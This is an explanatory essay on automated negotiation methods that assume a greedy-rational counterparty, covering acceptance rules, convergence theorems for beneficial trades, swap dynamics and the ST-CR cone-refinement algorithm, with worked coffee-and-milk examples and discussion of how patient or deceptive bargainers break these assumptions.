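# Negotiation methods that assume a greedy-rational counterparty, and what happens when the counterparty is deceptive or patient

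## What it means to assume a greedy-rational counterparty

In automated negotiation, computer programs bargain over prices, goods or contract terms with people or other programs. A program usually knows its own side's preferences but very little about those of its counterparty, the other side in the negotiation. In many settings, the only reply it gets to an offer is "accept" or "refuse". The program can learn from these replies only if its designer assumes something about how the counterparty chooses them. The simplest assumption is greedy rationality, which means that the counterparty accepts every offer that raises its utility now and refuses every offer that lowers it. Trading algorithms, pricing algorithms and some mediation procedures rely on this rule, often under different names.

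### A trade in coffee and milk

Murthy, Karabag and Topcu (2024), in *Sequential Resource Trading Using Comparison-Based Gradient Estimation*, study two agents who trade several goods with each other, and they use coffee and milk as their example. The offering agent proposes a trade. The responding agent accepts or refuses it, and the offering agent learns nothing else. A pair of numbers describes what an agent holds, so (1.7, 0.3) means 1.7 cups of coffee and 0.3 cups of milk. A utility function gives a number to each holding, higher for holdings the agent prefers. For someone who likes coffee with a dash of milk, Murthy and colleagues use the function

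$$u(c, m) = -\left[(c - 1.9)^2 + (m - 0.1)^2 + (0.1c - 1.9m)^2\right]$$

where $c$ is cups of coffee and $m$ is cups of milk. Utility peaks at zero, with 1.9 cups of coffee and 0.1 cups of milk, and falls as the holding moves away from that point. The last term ties the two goods together: how much milk this person wants depends on how much coffee there is.

The paper gives only the formula and a sample holding, so the trades that follow are an original illustration. Suppose the responding agent has this utility function and holds (1.7, 0.3). This is too much milk, and its utility is −0.24. The offering agent values each cup of coffee at 1 and each cup of milk at 2. It offers 0.1 cups of coffee for 0.1 cups of milk. The swap would move the responding agent to (1.8, 0.2) and raise its utility by 0.18, to −0.06. The offering agent would gain 0.1.

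The surplus is the total gain that a deal creates over no deal, here 0.28. Adding two agents' utilities assumes that both scales measure the same thing, and Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, doubts that such comparisons between people are always reasonable. Money makes the comparison easier. If an agent's utility is the value of what it gets minus the price it pays (quasi-linear utility), both sides count their gains in the same currency. A good worth 8 to the buyer and 5 to the seller creates a surplus of 3 at any price between the two, and the price only determines how they split it.

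An agent's reservation value is the worst deal it would accept over no deal. For a seller this is the lowest acceptable price, and for a buyer the highest. The coffee drinker would give away 0.1 cups of milk for nothing, and would even add up to about 0.22 cups of coffee to get rid of it, because the formula doesn't let the agent discard milk.

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change can make one party better off without making another worse off. After a second identical swap, the responding agent holds (1.9, 0.1), its favourite combination. The offering agent would accept another swap, but any further trade would hurt the responding agent, so the outcome is Pareto optimal. This is a weak standard because, as Endriss points out, giving everything to one agent also meets it, provided that agent always prefers more to less.

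An agent's preference gradient is the direction of change that raises its utility fastest from its current holdings. At (1.7, 0.3), the coffee drinker's gradient points towards four cups less milk for every extra cup of coffee. An agent's discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies the value of a gain for each round it must wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 0.18 in the next round is worth 0.162 now. A patient agent has a discount factor close to 1.

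### The acceptance rule, and what one answer reveals

An acceptance rule is the function by which an agent decides to accept or refuse an offer. In general it can depend on the time, on the history of the negotiation and on what the agent expects to happen next. The greedy-rational rule depends on none of these. Let $S$ be the responding agent's holding, $f$ its utility function, and $T$ the trade, written as the amounts the responding agent gives up, with negative numbers for what it receives. Then, in the version that Murthy and colleagues use,

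$$\text{accept } T \text{ if and only if } f(S - T) - f(S) \geq 0.$$

For the swap above, $T = (-0.1, 0.1)$ and the difference is 0.18, so the agent accepts. The reverse swap, coffee out and milk in, would lower its utility by 0.30, so the agent refuses. Papers differ on whether an agent accepts a trade that leaves its utility unchanged. The "hill-climbing" agents in *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) follow the same rule, except that they accept only strict improvements.

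The formula depends only on the present holdings and the holdings after the trade, so each answer is a truthful comparison of the two. "Accept" means that the agent likes $S - T$ at least as much as $S$, and "refuse" means that it prefers $S$. Negotiation therefore becomes a problem that mathematicians already study, that of finding the best point of an unknown function by asking which of two points is better. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, call the source of such answers a function comparison oracle, and compare it to the optician who asks "better or worse?" while changing lenses. Their oracle can make mistakes, but it must be right more than half the time when the two points differ in value. It may become less reliable as the values get closer. A greedy-rational counterparty is the special case of an oracle that never errs.

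Each answer is one bit of information, which gives the sign of the change in utility but not its size. If the offering agent asked the coffee drinker for 0.1 cups of milk and 0.2 cups of coffee in return for nothing, the answer would still be "accept", although the gain is only 0.017, less than a tenth of the gain from the even swap. The same limit applies when a platform sets prices. *Bilateral Trade* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2021) analyses a platform that posts one price to a seller and a buyer, each of whom accepts if the price is on the right side of their reservation value. The platform cannot tell how large the surplus was when both accept, or which price would have worked when one refuses. *Contextual Online Bilateral Trade* (2026) keeps this accept-or-refuse model and distinguishes two versions. In the two-bit version the platform sees each side's answer, and in the one-bit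 version it sees only whether the trade happened, so after a failure it doesn't know who refused.

A seller can quickly learn a buyer's value from truthful yes-or-no answers, even though each answer reveals little. Suppose the buyer's value for a good lies between 0 and 1. A seller who always posts the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range with every answer, and after ten answers knows the value to within a thousandth. But this works only if the answers are true. If the buyer's value is 0.7 and it refuses the opening price of 0.5, the seller will search only below 0.5 from then on, and later truthful answers won't correct the error.

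### Looking ahead, individual rationality and honesty

A greedy-rational agent is myopic, meaning that it considers only the present offer. This differs from the usual sense of "rational" in game theory, where an agent chooses a whole strategy and takes into account how its current answer will change later offers. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) compares the two kinds of agent in a setting where one buyer faces the same seller for many rounds. In round $t$ the good is worth $v_t$ to the buyer, the price is $p_t$, and the buyer weights that round by $\gamma_t$, which shrinks over time if the buyer is impatient. A forward-looking buyer chooses its answers to maximise the sum of $\gamma_t (v_t - p_t)$ over the rounds in which it accepts, while a greedy buyer accepts whenever $v_t \geq p_t$.

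Greedy and fully rational counterparties sometimes behave the same way. If a seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the buyer gains nothing by refusing a good price. Amin and colleagues note that the same holds when a new buyer arrives in every round and prices depend only on what earlier buyers did. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues work in such a setting, with a new seller and buyer each round, so a fully rational agent would follow the greedy rule there and nothing is lost by assuming it.

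Greedy and forward-looking agents behave differently when the counterparty will return with another offer. If the coffee drinker will make only one deal, and the offering agent opens with the lopsided demand for milk and coffee in return for nothing, a greedy agent accepts and gains 0.017. An agent that expects the even swap in the next round compares 0.017 with 0.18 times its discount factor, and refuses unless that factor is below about 0.1. Looking ahead can also lead an agent to accept a deal that a greedy agent would refuse. Endriss observes that an agent may accept a temporary loss if it opens up later gains, and he defends the myopic rule only for agents that are very risk-averse or cannot reason about the future. That description fits a simple trading program much better than a professional buyer.

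Individual rationality is a weaker condition than greedy rationality because it requires only that a deal leave an agent no worse off than no deal would. In the standard picture of negotiation, as Klein and colleagues describe it, each agent accepts *only* contracts above its reservation value. A greedy-rational agent must also accept *every* such contract when the alternative is its present position. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models negotiate, an offer that meets the simulated counterpart's reservation price is individually rational for it, but the counterpart accepts only with some probability and otherwise makes a counter-offer. A counter-offer therefore doesn't show that the original offer would have left the counterpart worse off.

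The two conditions can also use different baselines. After two swaps the coffee drinker has a utility of 0, and a third would lower it to −0.06. That is still well above the −0.24 it started with, so an agent that agreed to all three would be individually rational over the whole negotiation. A greedy agent refuses the third swap because it compares each offer with its current holdings. However, *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) applies the term "individual rationality" to each deal separately, against current holdings, which makes it very close to the greedy rule.

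Greedy rationality doesn't imply honesty, which concerns what an agent leads others to believe. A greedy-rational agent responds to offers according to its present preferences, but it can still lie about those preferences, for example by saying it dislikes coffee when it likes it. An honest agent can also turn down a good offer and say that it is holding out for a better one. When Amin and colleagues call the greedy buyer "truthful", they mean only that its acceptances track its values. Market designers likewise treat honesty and individual rationality as separate requirements. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, for example, list individual rationality alongside incentive compatibility, the property that no participant can gain by misrepresenting its preferences.

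### Why designers like the rule

Much of the appeal is that nobody has to disclose their preferences. People and firms often don't want to reveal a full utility function, and often couldn't write one down. Endriss calculates that a table of values for every combination of 20 indivisible goods would have over a million entries. Klein and colleagues consider a contract with 50 issues and two options for each, which allows roughly $10^{15}$ contracts. Under the greedy rule, the responding agent never has to produce such a table. It only has to evaluate two holdings and compare them. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues count simplicity and how little is required from participants among the main attractions of posting a fixed price.

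The assumption also saves the offering side effort. Many negotiation programs try to model the counterparty's preferences in full or plan their concessions around a deadline. The cone-refinement algorithm of Murthy and colleagues does neither. It uses refusals to narrow down the direction of the counterparty's preference gradient, and it can treat every refusal the same way because a greedy-rational counterparty refuses only offers that would not make it better off.

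That also makes the mathematics manageable, because once the designer has fixed how agents respond, they can prove where a long sequence of trades will end up. Endriss and colleagues prove several results of this kind, which they say apply only if strategic considerations do not prevent agents from making deals that would benefit them all. I think this is a real restriction on where the theorems apply, since bargainers with private information have an obvious motive to be strategic.

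### Three ways the assumption fails

The counterparty may follow a more complicated acceptance rule. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of negotiating programs in a simulated freight market. One program accepts an offer only if it clears a threshold that falls as the deadline nears, and on its last turn it accepts any offer that meets its reservation price. It can therefore refuse an offer early on and accept the same offer later, even though its preferences haven't changed.

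Negotiation can also fail when agents lie. Endriss and colleagues warn that agents may understate their interest in a deal to get a larger share of the surplus, and that they may then miss a deal that would benefit everyone.

The remaining failure is patient refusal, where the counterparty turns down profitable offers because it expects better ones. Amin and colleagues describe a buyer who rejects the early prices set by a seller's learning algorithm. The algorithm treats the refusals as evidence that the buyer places a low value on the good, and cuts the price.

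Patient refusal overlaps with lying, and Amin and colleagues call a buyer who refuses this way deceptive. But an agent can misstate its preferences in conversation without losing anything, while a buyer who refuses a good price gives up that round's surplus and, if its discount factor is low, may never earn it back.

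## Why trades that each party gains from can lead to an efficient outcome

Refusing one deal can also prevent later deals that depend on it. If every agent in a group follows the greedy rule, the group can reach the best possible division of its goods by trading, without a central planner. Endriss and colleagues prove this in a model that builds on work by the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, who showed in 1998 that self-interested agents who trade tasks end up with the cheapest arrangement. Their short proof relies on the greedy rule in two places.

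### Goods, deals and side payments

The model has a finite number of agents and goods. Agents can't split or share a good, so each good has exactly one owner at a time. An allocation lists who owns what. An agent's utility depends only on its own bundle of goods, but it can depend on that bundle in any way, so two goods may be worth more together than separately.

A deal replaces one allocation with another. It can move a single good between two agents, or many goods among many agents at once. Agents can also pay each other. Agent $i$ pays an amount $p(i)$, which is negative if it receives money, and all the payments add up to zero. A deal from allocation $A$ to allocation $A'$ is individually rational if some set of payments gives

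$$u_i(A') - u_i(A) > p(i)$$

for every agent whose bundle changes. An agent whose new bundle is worth 3 less to it therefore agrees only if it receives more than 3. This is the greedy rule with money included, in the strict version where an agent refuses a deal that leaves it exactly as well off as before.

### Why trading ends at the highest total

The main step is a lemma that a deal is individually rational exactly when it raises the group's total utility. One direction follows from adding up the inequalities for all agents, in which each agent's change in utility exceeds its payment. The payments add up to zero, so total utility must rise.

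For the other direction, suppose a deal raises the total by a surplus of $\Delta$ in a group of $n$ agents. Let each agent pay its own gain minus an equal share of the surplus:

$$p(i) = u_i(A') - u_i(A) - \frac{\Delta}{n}.$$

These payments add up to $\Delta - \Delta = 0$, and every agent ends up $\Delta/n$ better off. So whenever a deal raises the total, some set of payments makes it attractive to everyone.

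The theorem is that any sequence of individually rational deals eventually reaches an allocation with the highest possible total utility. Each deal raises the total, so the agents never return to an earlier allocation, and since there are only finitely many allocations, trading must stop. It cannot stop below the highest total, because a deal that went straight to the best allocation would raise the total. By the lemma, that deal would be individually rational, so the agents would keep trading.

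The theorem matters because it covers any sequence of beneficial deals. Agents can make whichever deals they find first and still be able to reach an efficient outcome, and if they run out of time, they keep the gains so far. Endriss and colleagues concede that the result may look almost trivial, since a single unrestricted deal can rearrange everything at once. But agents still have to find the deals, and Endriss notes that finding the best allocation is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

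Agents refuse deals that hurt them, so every deal raises the total. They also accept every deal that helps them, so trading doesn't stop too early. An agent that is individually rational only in the weaker sense still refuses harmful deals but sometimes turns down good ones, so trading can stop too early.

### Trading without money

The theorem also assumes that agents can always afford the payments, which Endriss and colleagues find questionable for many allocation problems. In their example, agent 1 owns a good worth 4 to it and 7 to agent 2. With money, agent 2 could buy the good for 5.5 and both would gain. Without money, agent 1 would get nothing in return, so it keeps the good and the total value stays at 4.

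Endriss and colleagues call a deal cooperatively rational if no agent loses and at least one gains, and they prove that any sequence of such deals ends in a Pareto optimal allocation. As before, each deal raises the total, so trading eventually stops. If the final allocation were not Pareto optimal, another deal could still help someone and hurt nobody. But this result is much weaker than the previous one. In the example, the allocation with a total of 4 is already Pareto optimal, because moving the good would hurt agent 1.

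Suppose agent 1 owns a good that is worthless to it, and agent 2 values the good at 5 but has nothing to give in return. Murthy and colleagues' version of the greedy rule accepts ties, which are trades that leave an agent no better or worse off, so agent 1 would hand the good over. Under the strict version, agent 1 would refuse, and the resulting allocation wouldn't be Pareto optimal. If the agents could use money, a tiny payment from agent 2 would let both gain from the trade.

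### When one good at a time is enough

Large deals are hard to find and coordinate, so designers would prefer agents to trade one good at a time. With side payments, such trades always lead to the highest total utility for the group if utilities are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of what its goods are worth separately. The total is then the sum of each good's value to its current owner. If the total is not as high as it could be, some agent must own a good that another agent values more, and selling it to that other agent raises the total.

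Endriss and colleagues prove the same result for deals without payments in a narrower case, where utilities are additive and every good is worth either 0 or 1 to each agent. They also report a later proof that the guarantee for one-good deals with payments still holds if agents with additive utilities also assign some value to owning nothing, but fails for any broader class of utility functions.

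The following example, simplified from one in the paper, shows what goes wrong when goods are worth more together than separately. Agent 1 owns two goods, which it values at 4 as a pair and at nothing separately. Agent 2 values the pair at 10 and either good alone at nothing.

| Owner of the goods | Utility of agent 1 | Utility of agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 owns both | 4 | 0 | 4 |
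| Each agent owns one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 owns both | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If agent 1 gives up one good, it loses 4, so it would want more than 4 in return. Agent 2 gains nothing from a single good, so it will pay nothing. If the agents can only trade one good at a time, no trade happens and the total value stays at 4. Transferring both goods together creates a surplus of 6, and both agents gain at any price between 4 and 10.

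Agent 2 could try to overcome the obstacle by accepting a temporary loss. Suppose it pays 5 for the first good, and agent 1 then asks 9 for the other half of the pair. A greedy agent 2 accepts, because completing the pair is worth 10 to it, but it has then paid 14 for goods worth 10. *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation* (Dunne, 2005) gives a related reason to insist on an immediate gain from every deal. The other side may never propose the later deals that would make up for an early loss. Dunne compares offers that require an early loss to chain letters, which most people ignore despite the promised reward.

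### When no other deal will do

In the example, the joint transfer is the only way to reach the best allocation. Endriss and colleagues prove that the same can be true of any deal that doesn't split into two unrelated parts. However many agents and goods such a deal involves, there are utility functions and a starting allocation for which every individually rational sequence of deals leading to the highest total utility includes that exact deal. The result excludes deals such as agent 1 giving a good to agent 2 while agent 3 gives one to agent 4, because the agents can carry out the two parts separately.

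The proof constructs utility functions for which only the allocation after the deal has a higher total utility than the starting one. Any other first deal would fail to raise the total, so some agent would refuse it. The result holds even if extra goods never make an agent worse off, and even if agents value each bundle at either 0 or 1. A similar theorem holds for trading without payments. A protocol that limits deals to two agents, or to a few goods, therefore can't guarantee the best outcome for all preferences.

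The theorem doesn't show how often large deals are necessary. Damamme, Beynier and colleagues (2015) tested this in a simpler setting in *The Power of Swap Deals in Distributed Resource Allocation*. Each agent owns one good, there is no money, and agents meet in random pairs and swap if both gain. When the agents' preferences were random and unrelated, swapping reached a Pareto optimal allocation about 75% of the time with 10 agents, 50% with 14, and almost never with 30 or more. Swapping can fail to reach one even with only three agents. If agent 1 most wants agent 3's good, agent 3 most wants agent 2's and agent 2 most wants agent 1's, and each ranks its own good second, no two of them will swap, although a three-way exchange would give everyone their favourite.

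Swapping did better on real rankings of sushi and T-shirts, where people's tastes overlap. Damamme and colleagues also prove that swapping always reaches a Pareto optimal allocation when preferences are single-peaked, as when the goods differ in size and each agent likes them less the further they are from its ideal size. However, *Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* (2019) gives a case where no sequence of improving swaps leads to a particular Pareto optimal allocation, even though that allocation would improve on the starting point. In *On the Convergence of Swap Dynamics to Pareto-Optimal Matchings*, Brandt and Wilczynski (2024) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some sequence of swaps ends in a Pareto optimal allocation when preferences are unrestricted.

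Small deals can also take a very long time. Dunne constructs a case with two agents and four goods in which agent 1 starts with nothing and ends up with three of the goods. A single joint deal would do this. One good at a time, it takes seven deals, because agent 1 has to acquire one good, give it back and acquire it again, and has to take and return another that it won't keep. With $m$ goods, where $m$ is at least 7, the shortest route can require at least

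$$\frac{77}{256}\, 2^m - 2$$

deals, which is 315,390 for 20 goods. Dunne admits that the utility functions behind this figure are highly artificial. If extra goods never make an agent worse off, the corresponding bound for 20 goods is only 613.

### Who gets the surplus

Long routes give agents many chances to refuse. In Dunne's four-good case, only one route of one-good deals is individually rational, and each deal along it raises the total by 1, from 1 up to 8. If either agent refuses the third deal, the total stays at 3. An agent might refuse even though the deal would benefit it, because the theorems don't specify how the agents divide the gains.

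In the two-good example, any price between 4 and 10 leads to the same total. The payment formula in the lemma gives a price of 7, which splits the surplus of 6 equally, but the formula is there only to prove that suitable payments exist. Endriss and colleagues don't model how agents settle on a price. They assume that a deal goes ahead as long as some price would let each party gain.

A greedy agent is therefore in a weak position. If agent 2 makes the offers and knows that agent 1 is greedy, it can offer 4.01 for the pair and keep 5.99 of the surplus. If agent 1 makes the offers to a greedy agent 2, it can ask for 9.99. Because an agent that accepts every beneficial offer gets almost none of the surplus, agent 1 has a motive to refuse 4.01 and wait for 7 or 9. Whether it gains by waiting depends on how patient each side is. While agent 1 holds out, the total stays at 4, and no other trade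 can get around the refusal.

The problem gets worse as more agents have to agree. In the version of the necessity proof where bundles are worth only 0 or 1, the indispensable deal raises one agent's utility by 1 and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Each of the other agents whose bundle changes can block the deal, and will agree only if paid. If two of them demand 0.6 each, the deal fails because their combined demands exceed the total surplus of 1.

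Endriss and colleagues study how given acceptance rules affect the group as a whole. They explicitly leave the question of why an agent would adopt such a rule to mechanism design, the field that designs rules under which agents do best by behaving as the designer intends. Limiting the size of deals causes problems in that field too. Ekici and Yenmez (2026) prove in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects* that, when the size of exchanges is capped, no truthful procedure meets even weak rationality conditions.

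The gap is less serious when one owner controls all the agents. Endriss suggests that one can also read the convergence theorem as advice on how to build agents. A firm that runs every agent in a system can program them all to accept any beneficial deal, because it keeps the whole surplus however they split it. When the agents have different owners, each owner gains from a larger share and can program its agent to hold out for one.

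## Learning preferences from acceptances and refusals

The convergence theorems assume that agents keep making deals that benefit them, but don't cover how an agent finds such a deal without knowing what the other side wants. Murthy and colleagues propose an algorithm for this, Sequential Trading with Cone Refinement (ST-CR). The offering agent proposes small trades and uses each refusal to rule out some of the directions in which the responding agent's preference gradient might point.

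Knowing the gradient is enough because the trades are small. Let $g$ be the responding agent's gradient at its current holding $S$, and let $T$ be the trade, again written as what the responding agent gives up. Then

$$f(S - T) - f(S) \approx -\,g \cdot T,$$

where $g \cdot T$ multiplies the gradient's entry for each good by the amount the agent gives up, and adds the results. A greedy-rational agent accepts when $g \cdot T$ is negative and refuses when it is positive. An offering agent that knew the direction of $g$ would therefore know which small trades to propose.

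### From refusals to a narrower cone

If the responding agent has already accepted a trade, ST-CR starts by offering the same trade again. A small trade barely changes the gradient of a smooth utility function, so a trade that helped once will probably help again. This works less well as the remaining gains from trade shrink, because the repeated trade eventually overshoots.

ST-CR then probes each good once. The offering agent asks for an amount $d$ of the good in return for nothing, or offers to give that amount away if it has too much. If the responding agent accepts, the agents trade and the search starts again from their new holdings. The coffee drinker from the first section, who holds too much milk, would refuse to give up 0.1 cups of coffee for nothing but would give up 0.1 cups of milk, because that raises its utility from −0.24 to −0.09.

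If the responding agent refuses all $n$ probes, where $n$ is the number of goods, ST-CR infers the sign of every entry in that agent's gradient. For example, a greedy-rational agent that refuses to give up a little coffee for nothing presumably doesn't want less coffee. This inference depends on greedy rationality, because an agent with another reason to refuse might be happy to give up the coffee.

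The algorithm now encloses the possible gradient directions in a cone, which contains every direction within a half-angle $\theta$ of its axis $\tau$. The axis initially points to the middle of the region that remains after the probes, and $\theta$ starts at 90°.

Next, the offering agent makes up to $n-1$ offers at right angles to the axis and to each other, again choosing the direction of each trade to its own benefit. An offer at right angles to the axis splits the cone in half. If the responding agent refuses, the algorithm concludes that $g \cdot T > 0$ and discards the half of the cone where $g \cdot T$ is negative. ST-CR relies on greedy rationality mainly for this inference.

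After $n-1$ refusals, what remains is a wedge of the old cone. ST-CR encloses it in a new cone, whose axis is the average direction of the old axis and $n-1$ vectors on the old cone's edge, each tilted towards one of the refused trades. With the axis $\tau$ and the trades $T_i$ scaled to length 1, these vectors are

$$w_i = \tau\cos\theta + T_i\sin\theta,$$

and the new half-angle $\theta'$ satisfies

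$$\sin\theta' = \sin\theta\,\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{2n}}.$$

The offering agent then makes another round of offers at right angles to the new axis. It continues until the responding agent accepts, the budget of offers runs out, or the cone becomes narrower than a preset limit.

The offering agent doesn't start with the trade it would like best. Murthy and colleagues considered having it do so, but if the responding agent refuses that trade, every remaining offer in the round has to be at right angles to it, and so would bring the offering agent very little.

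ST-CR learns about the gradient only from refusals. An acceptance ends the search, and the implementation then reuses the old cone for the new holdings, widening it slightly in case the gradient has changed direction. The algorithm in *Contextual Online Bilateral Trade* also halves regions of possible valuations, but in the one-bit version, where either trader could have caused a failed trade, it updates only after successful trades.

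### An example with two goods

The following trades are an original illustration. The offering agent values a cup of coffee at 1 and a cup of milk at 2, as before. A new responding agent values coffee at 2 and milk at 3. Both agents want more of both goods, but they can still both gain from a trade. The offering agent gains by selling coffee for more than half a cup of milk per cup, and the responding agent gains by buying it for less than two thirds. Neither agent knows the other's values, and each offer has size 0.1.

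| What the responding agent would do | Answer | New axis (coffee : milk) | New half-angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 0.1 coffee for nothing | Refuse | | |
| Give 0.1 milk for nothing | Refuse | 1 : 1 | 90° |
| Receive 0.071 coffee, give 0.071 milk | Refuse | 0 : 1 | 60° |
| Give 0.1 coffee for nothing | Refuse | 1 : 1.73 | 48.6° |
| Receive 0.087 coffee, give 0.05 milk | Accept | | |

The last trade exchanges 0.58 cups of milk for each cup of coffee. The offering agent gains 0.013 and the responding agent gains 0.023. The cone is still very wide, but its axis is within 4° of the responding agent's true gradient. ST-CR can find a good trade long before it has learned the counterparty's preferences precisely.

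The fourth offer is wasted because it repeats the first. The starting cone is wider than the quadrant it encloses, so the algorithm discards part of what it learned from the probes and has to learn it again.

### Why a greedy agent's refusal can mislead

The method of cutting a cone comes from Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2021), in *Smooth Convex Optimization using Sub-Zeroth-Order Oracles*, which shows how to minimise an unknown function by comparing its values at pairs of points. If every cut is correct, they prove, the new cone can be narrower than the one in ST-CR:

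$$\sin\theta' = \sin\theta\,\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{n}}.$$

Our own calculation for the first round shows where this factor comes from. Cutting a 90° cone $n-1$ times leaves the region between $n$ perpendicular directions, like the corner of a room. The direction through the middle of the corner makes the same angle with all $n$ edges. The cosine of that angle is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so its sine is $\sqrt{1 - 1/n}$.

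ST-CR needs a wider cone because some of its cuts are wrong even when the responding agent is perfectly greedy. The utility function curves, so a trade in a good direction can lower the agent's utility if it is too large. Suppose the coffee drinker holds 1.85 cups of coffee and 0.15 cups of milk (another original example). Swapping 0.05 cups of milk for the same amount of coffee would give it its favourite combination. If the offering agent instead proposes swapping 0.15 cups, the drinker would end up with 2 cups of coffee and no milk, and its utility would fall from −0.015 to −0.06. The drinker refuses, and ST-CR wrongly infers that it doesn't want to exchange milk for coffee.

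Karabag and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing three points on a line, the current one and one on each side. If the function rises from each point to the next, they know which way it slopes at the middle point. If the middle point is the best of the three, they mark the slope as unknown and don't cut in that direction. An offering agent can't easily copy this, because one of the two comparisons would require it to offer the reverse trade, and it would usually lose if the responding agent accepted.

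Murthy and colleagues instead limit how much harm a wrong cut can do. They assume that the responding agent's utility function is $\beta$-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of distance. A trade of size $d$ then changes utility by at least

$$-\,g \cdot T - \frac{\beta d^2}{2}.$$

A greedy agent refuses only if the change is zero or negative, so $-g \cdot T$ can be at most $\beta d^2/2$. Dividing by $d$ shows that the initial slope of utility along a refused trade is at most $\beta d/2$. For the coffee drinker's utility function, $\beta$ is about 9.24, and a swap of 0.15 cups has size $0.15\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.21. The limit on the slope is therefore about 0.98, and the actual slope is 0.42. Smaller trades lower the limit, which also limits the size of the algorithm's mistakes. The limit holds only for greedy agents, because an agent that refuses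 in the hope of a better offer can turn down a trade with any slope.

The proof then uses an imaginary gradient, identical to the true one except that its sign is flipped in every direction where ST-CR inferred the wrong sign. All the cuts are correct for this imaginary gradient, so it lies inside the narrower cone of Karabag and colleagues. If utility is steep enough along the axis or along one of the refused trades, the flipped directions make up only a small part of the true gradient, so the two gradients point almost the same way and the wider cone contains the true one. With three goods, the first round shrinks the cone's half-angle from 90° to 65.9° under the wider rule, compared with 54.7° under the narrower one, a margin of about 11°.

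If utility isn't steep in any of these directions, the true gradient may fall outside the cone. But then the whole gradient is small, so the responding agent is close to its best holding and has little to gain from any trade.

### What a run of refusals proves

The main theorem in the paper follows from these two cases. Suppose that the responding agent's utility is $\beta$-smooth and that it refuses $k$ offers in a row at the same holdings. Write

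$$r = \left(1 - \frac{1}{2n}\right)^{j/2},$$

where $j$ is the number of completed rounds of cuts after the $n$ probes, which is $(k-n)/(n-1)$ rounded down. Then at least one of the following is true:

- The angle between the two agents' gradients is less than $2\arcsin r$.
- No trade $T$ can raise the responding agent's utility by more than $d\kappa\sqrt{n}\,\beta\,\lVert T\rVert + \beta\lVert T\rVert^2/2$, where $\lVert T\rVert$ is the size of the trade. If the utility function is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, the second term drops out.

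After $k$ refusals, the cone has half-angle $\arcsin r$. The responding agent's gradient lies inside it by the argument above. The offering agent's gradient does too, because that agent only offers trades that benefit it according to its gradient, and each cut keeps the side of the cone that the refused trade points to. The angle between the two gradients is therefore at most $2\arcsin r$.

Agents with similar gradients have little room for trade, because they value goods in nearly the same proportions. If both value a cup of milk at 1.5 cups of coffee, no price benefits both. If their values differ slightly, a narrow range of prices does, but each gains very little for the amount they trade.

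The paper's corollary turns this into a statement about efficiency. An outcome is weakly Pareto optimal if no feasible trade makes both agents better off, and $\varepsilon$-weakly Pareto optimal if no feasible trade raises both agents' utilities by more than $\varepsilon$. The corollary requires that both utility functions be concave, and that at least one of them be $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that utility changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $\delta$ is the size of the largest feasible trade, then after $k$ refusals the current holdings are $\varepsilon$-weakly Pareto optimal with

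$$\varepsilon = \max\left\{\delta L \sin(2\arcsin r),\;\; d\kappa\sqrt{n}\,\beta\,\delta\right\}.$$

Concavity matters because the algorithm tests only small trades. A concave function can't rise more over any distance than its gradient at the starting point implies, so a result about small trades also limits what larger ones could achieve. The previous section's example of two goods that were worthless separately but valuable as a pair breaks this condition.

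The guarantee takes many refusals to become useful. By an original calculation from the formula, it takes 57 refusals with three goods and 193 with five to show that the gradients are within 10° of each other. The narrower cone would require only 29 and 93, so allowing for wrong cuts roughly doubles the number of offers. The sine in the first term is also a valid limit only once $2\arcsin r$ is 90° or less, which takes 11 refusals with three goods. Another theorem in the paper avoids this problem by capping the angle at 90°.

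The second term is harder to make small. The number $\kappa$ comes from an equation that balances the risk of wrong cuts against the room in the wider cone. It grows as the cone narrows, because a narrower cone leaves less room for error. For three goods and 57 refusals, $\kappa$ is about 200 with the constant in the theorem's statement and about 400 with the constant in its proof, which is twice as large. The bound is then informative only if the trades are tiny. The offering agent also can't calculate the bound without assuming a value for $\beta$, which describes the counterparty's utility function.

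### What happens if the counterparty keeps accepting

A different theorem covers agents that trade forever. It assumes that both utility functions are smooth, bounded above and strongly concave, meaning that they curve downwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. The trades have to shrink slowly enough that their sizes add up to infinity, but fast enough that the squares of their sizes have a finite sum, as with sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Every accepted trade also has to point reasonably close to the direction that at least one agent likes best.

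Under these conditions at least one agent's gradient shrinks to zero, which means that agent approaches its favourite holding. The result is weakly Pareto optimal, because nothing can make that agent better off. The other agent may still do poorly, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them gets its favourite holding.

The offering agent can't check the condition on directions in advance, because it doesn't know the other agent's gradient. Murthy and colleagues prove that in each round, either some offer satisfies the condition or the current holdings are approximately weakly Pareto optimal. They suggest picking at random among the right-angled offers, so that a suitable one is likely to come up.

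### Weighing beliefs instead of cutting a cone

An offering agent can also keep a list of possible preferences and adjust how likely each one seems. Murthy and colleagues compare ST-CR with a method of this kind, adapted from the greedy concession algorithm in *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains* by Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues. The "greedy" in the algorithm's name refers to how it selects offers, not to greedy rationality.

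In the original version, the offering agent has a probability $p$ that the counterparty will accept each possible outcome, and a utility $U$ for each outcome. It plans a sequence of offers to make until the counterparty accepts one. With two offers, the expected utility is

$$p_1 U_1 + (1 - p_1)\,p_2 U_2.$$

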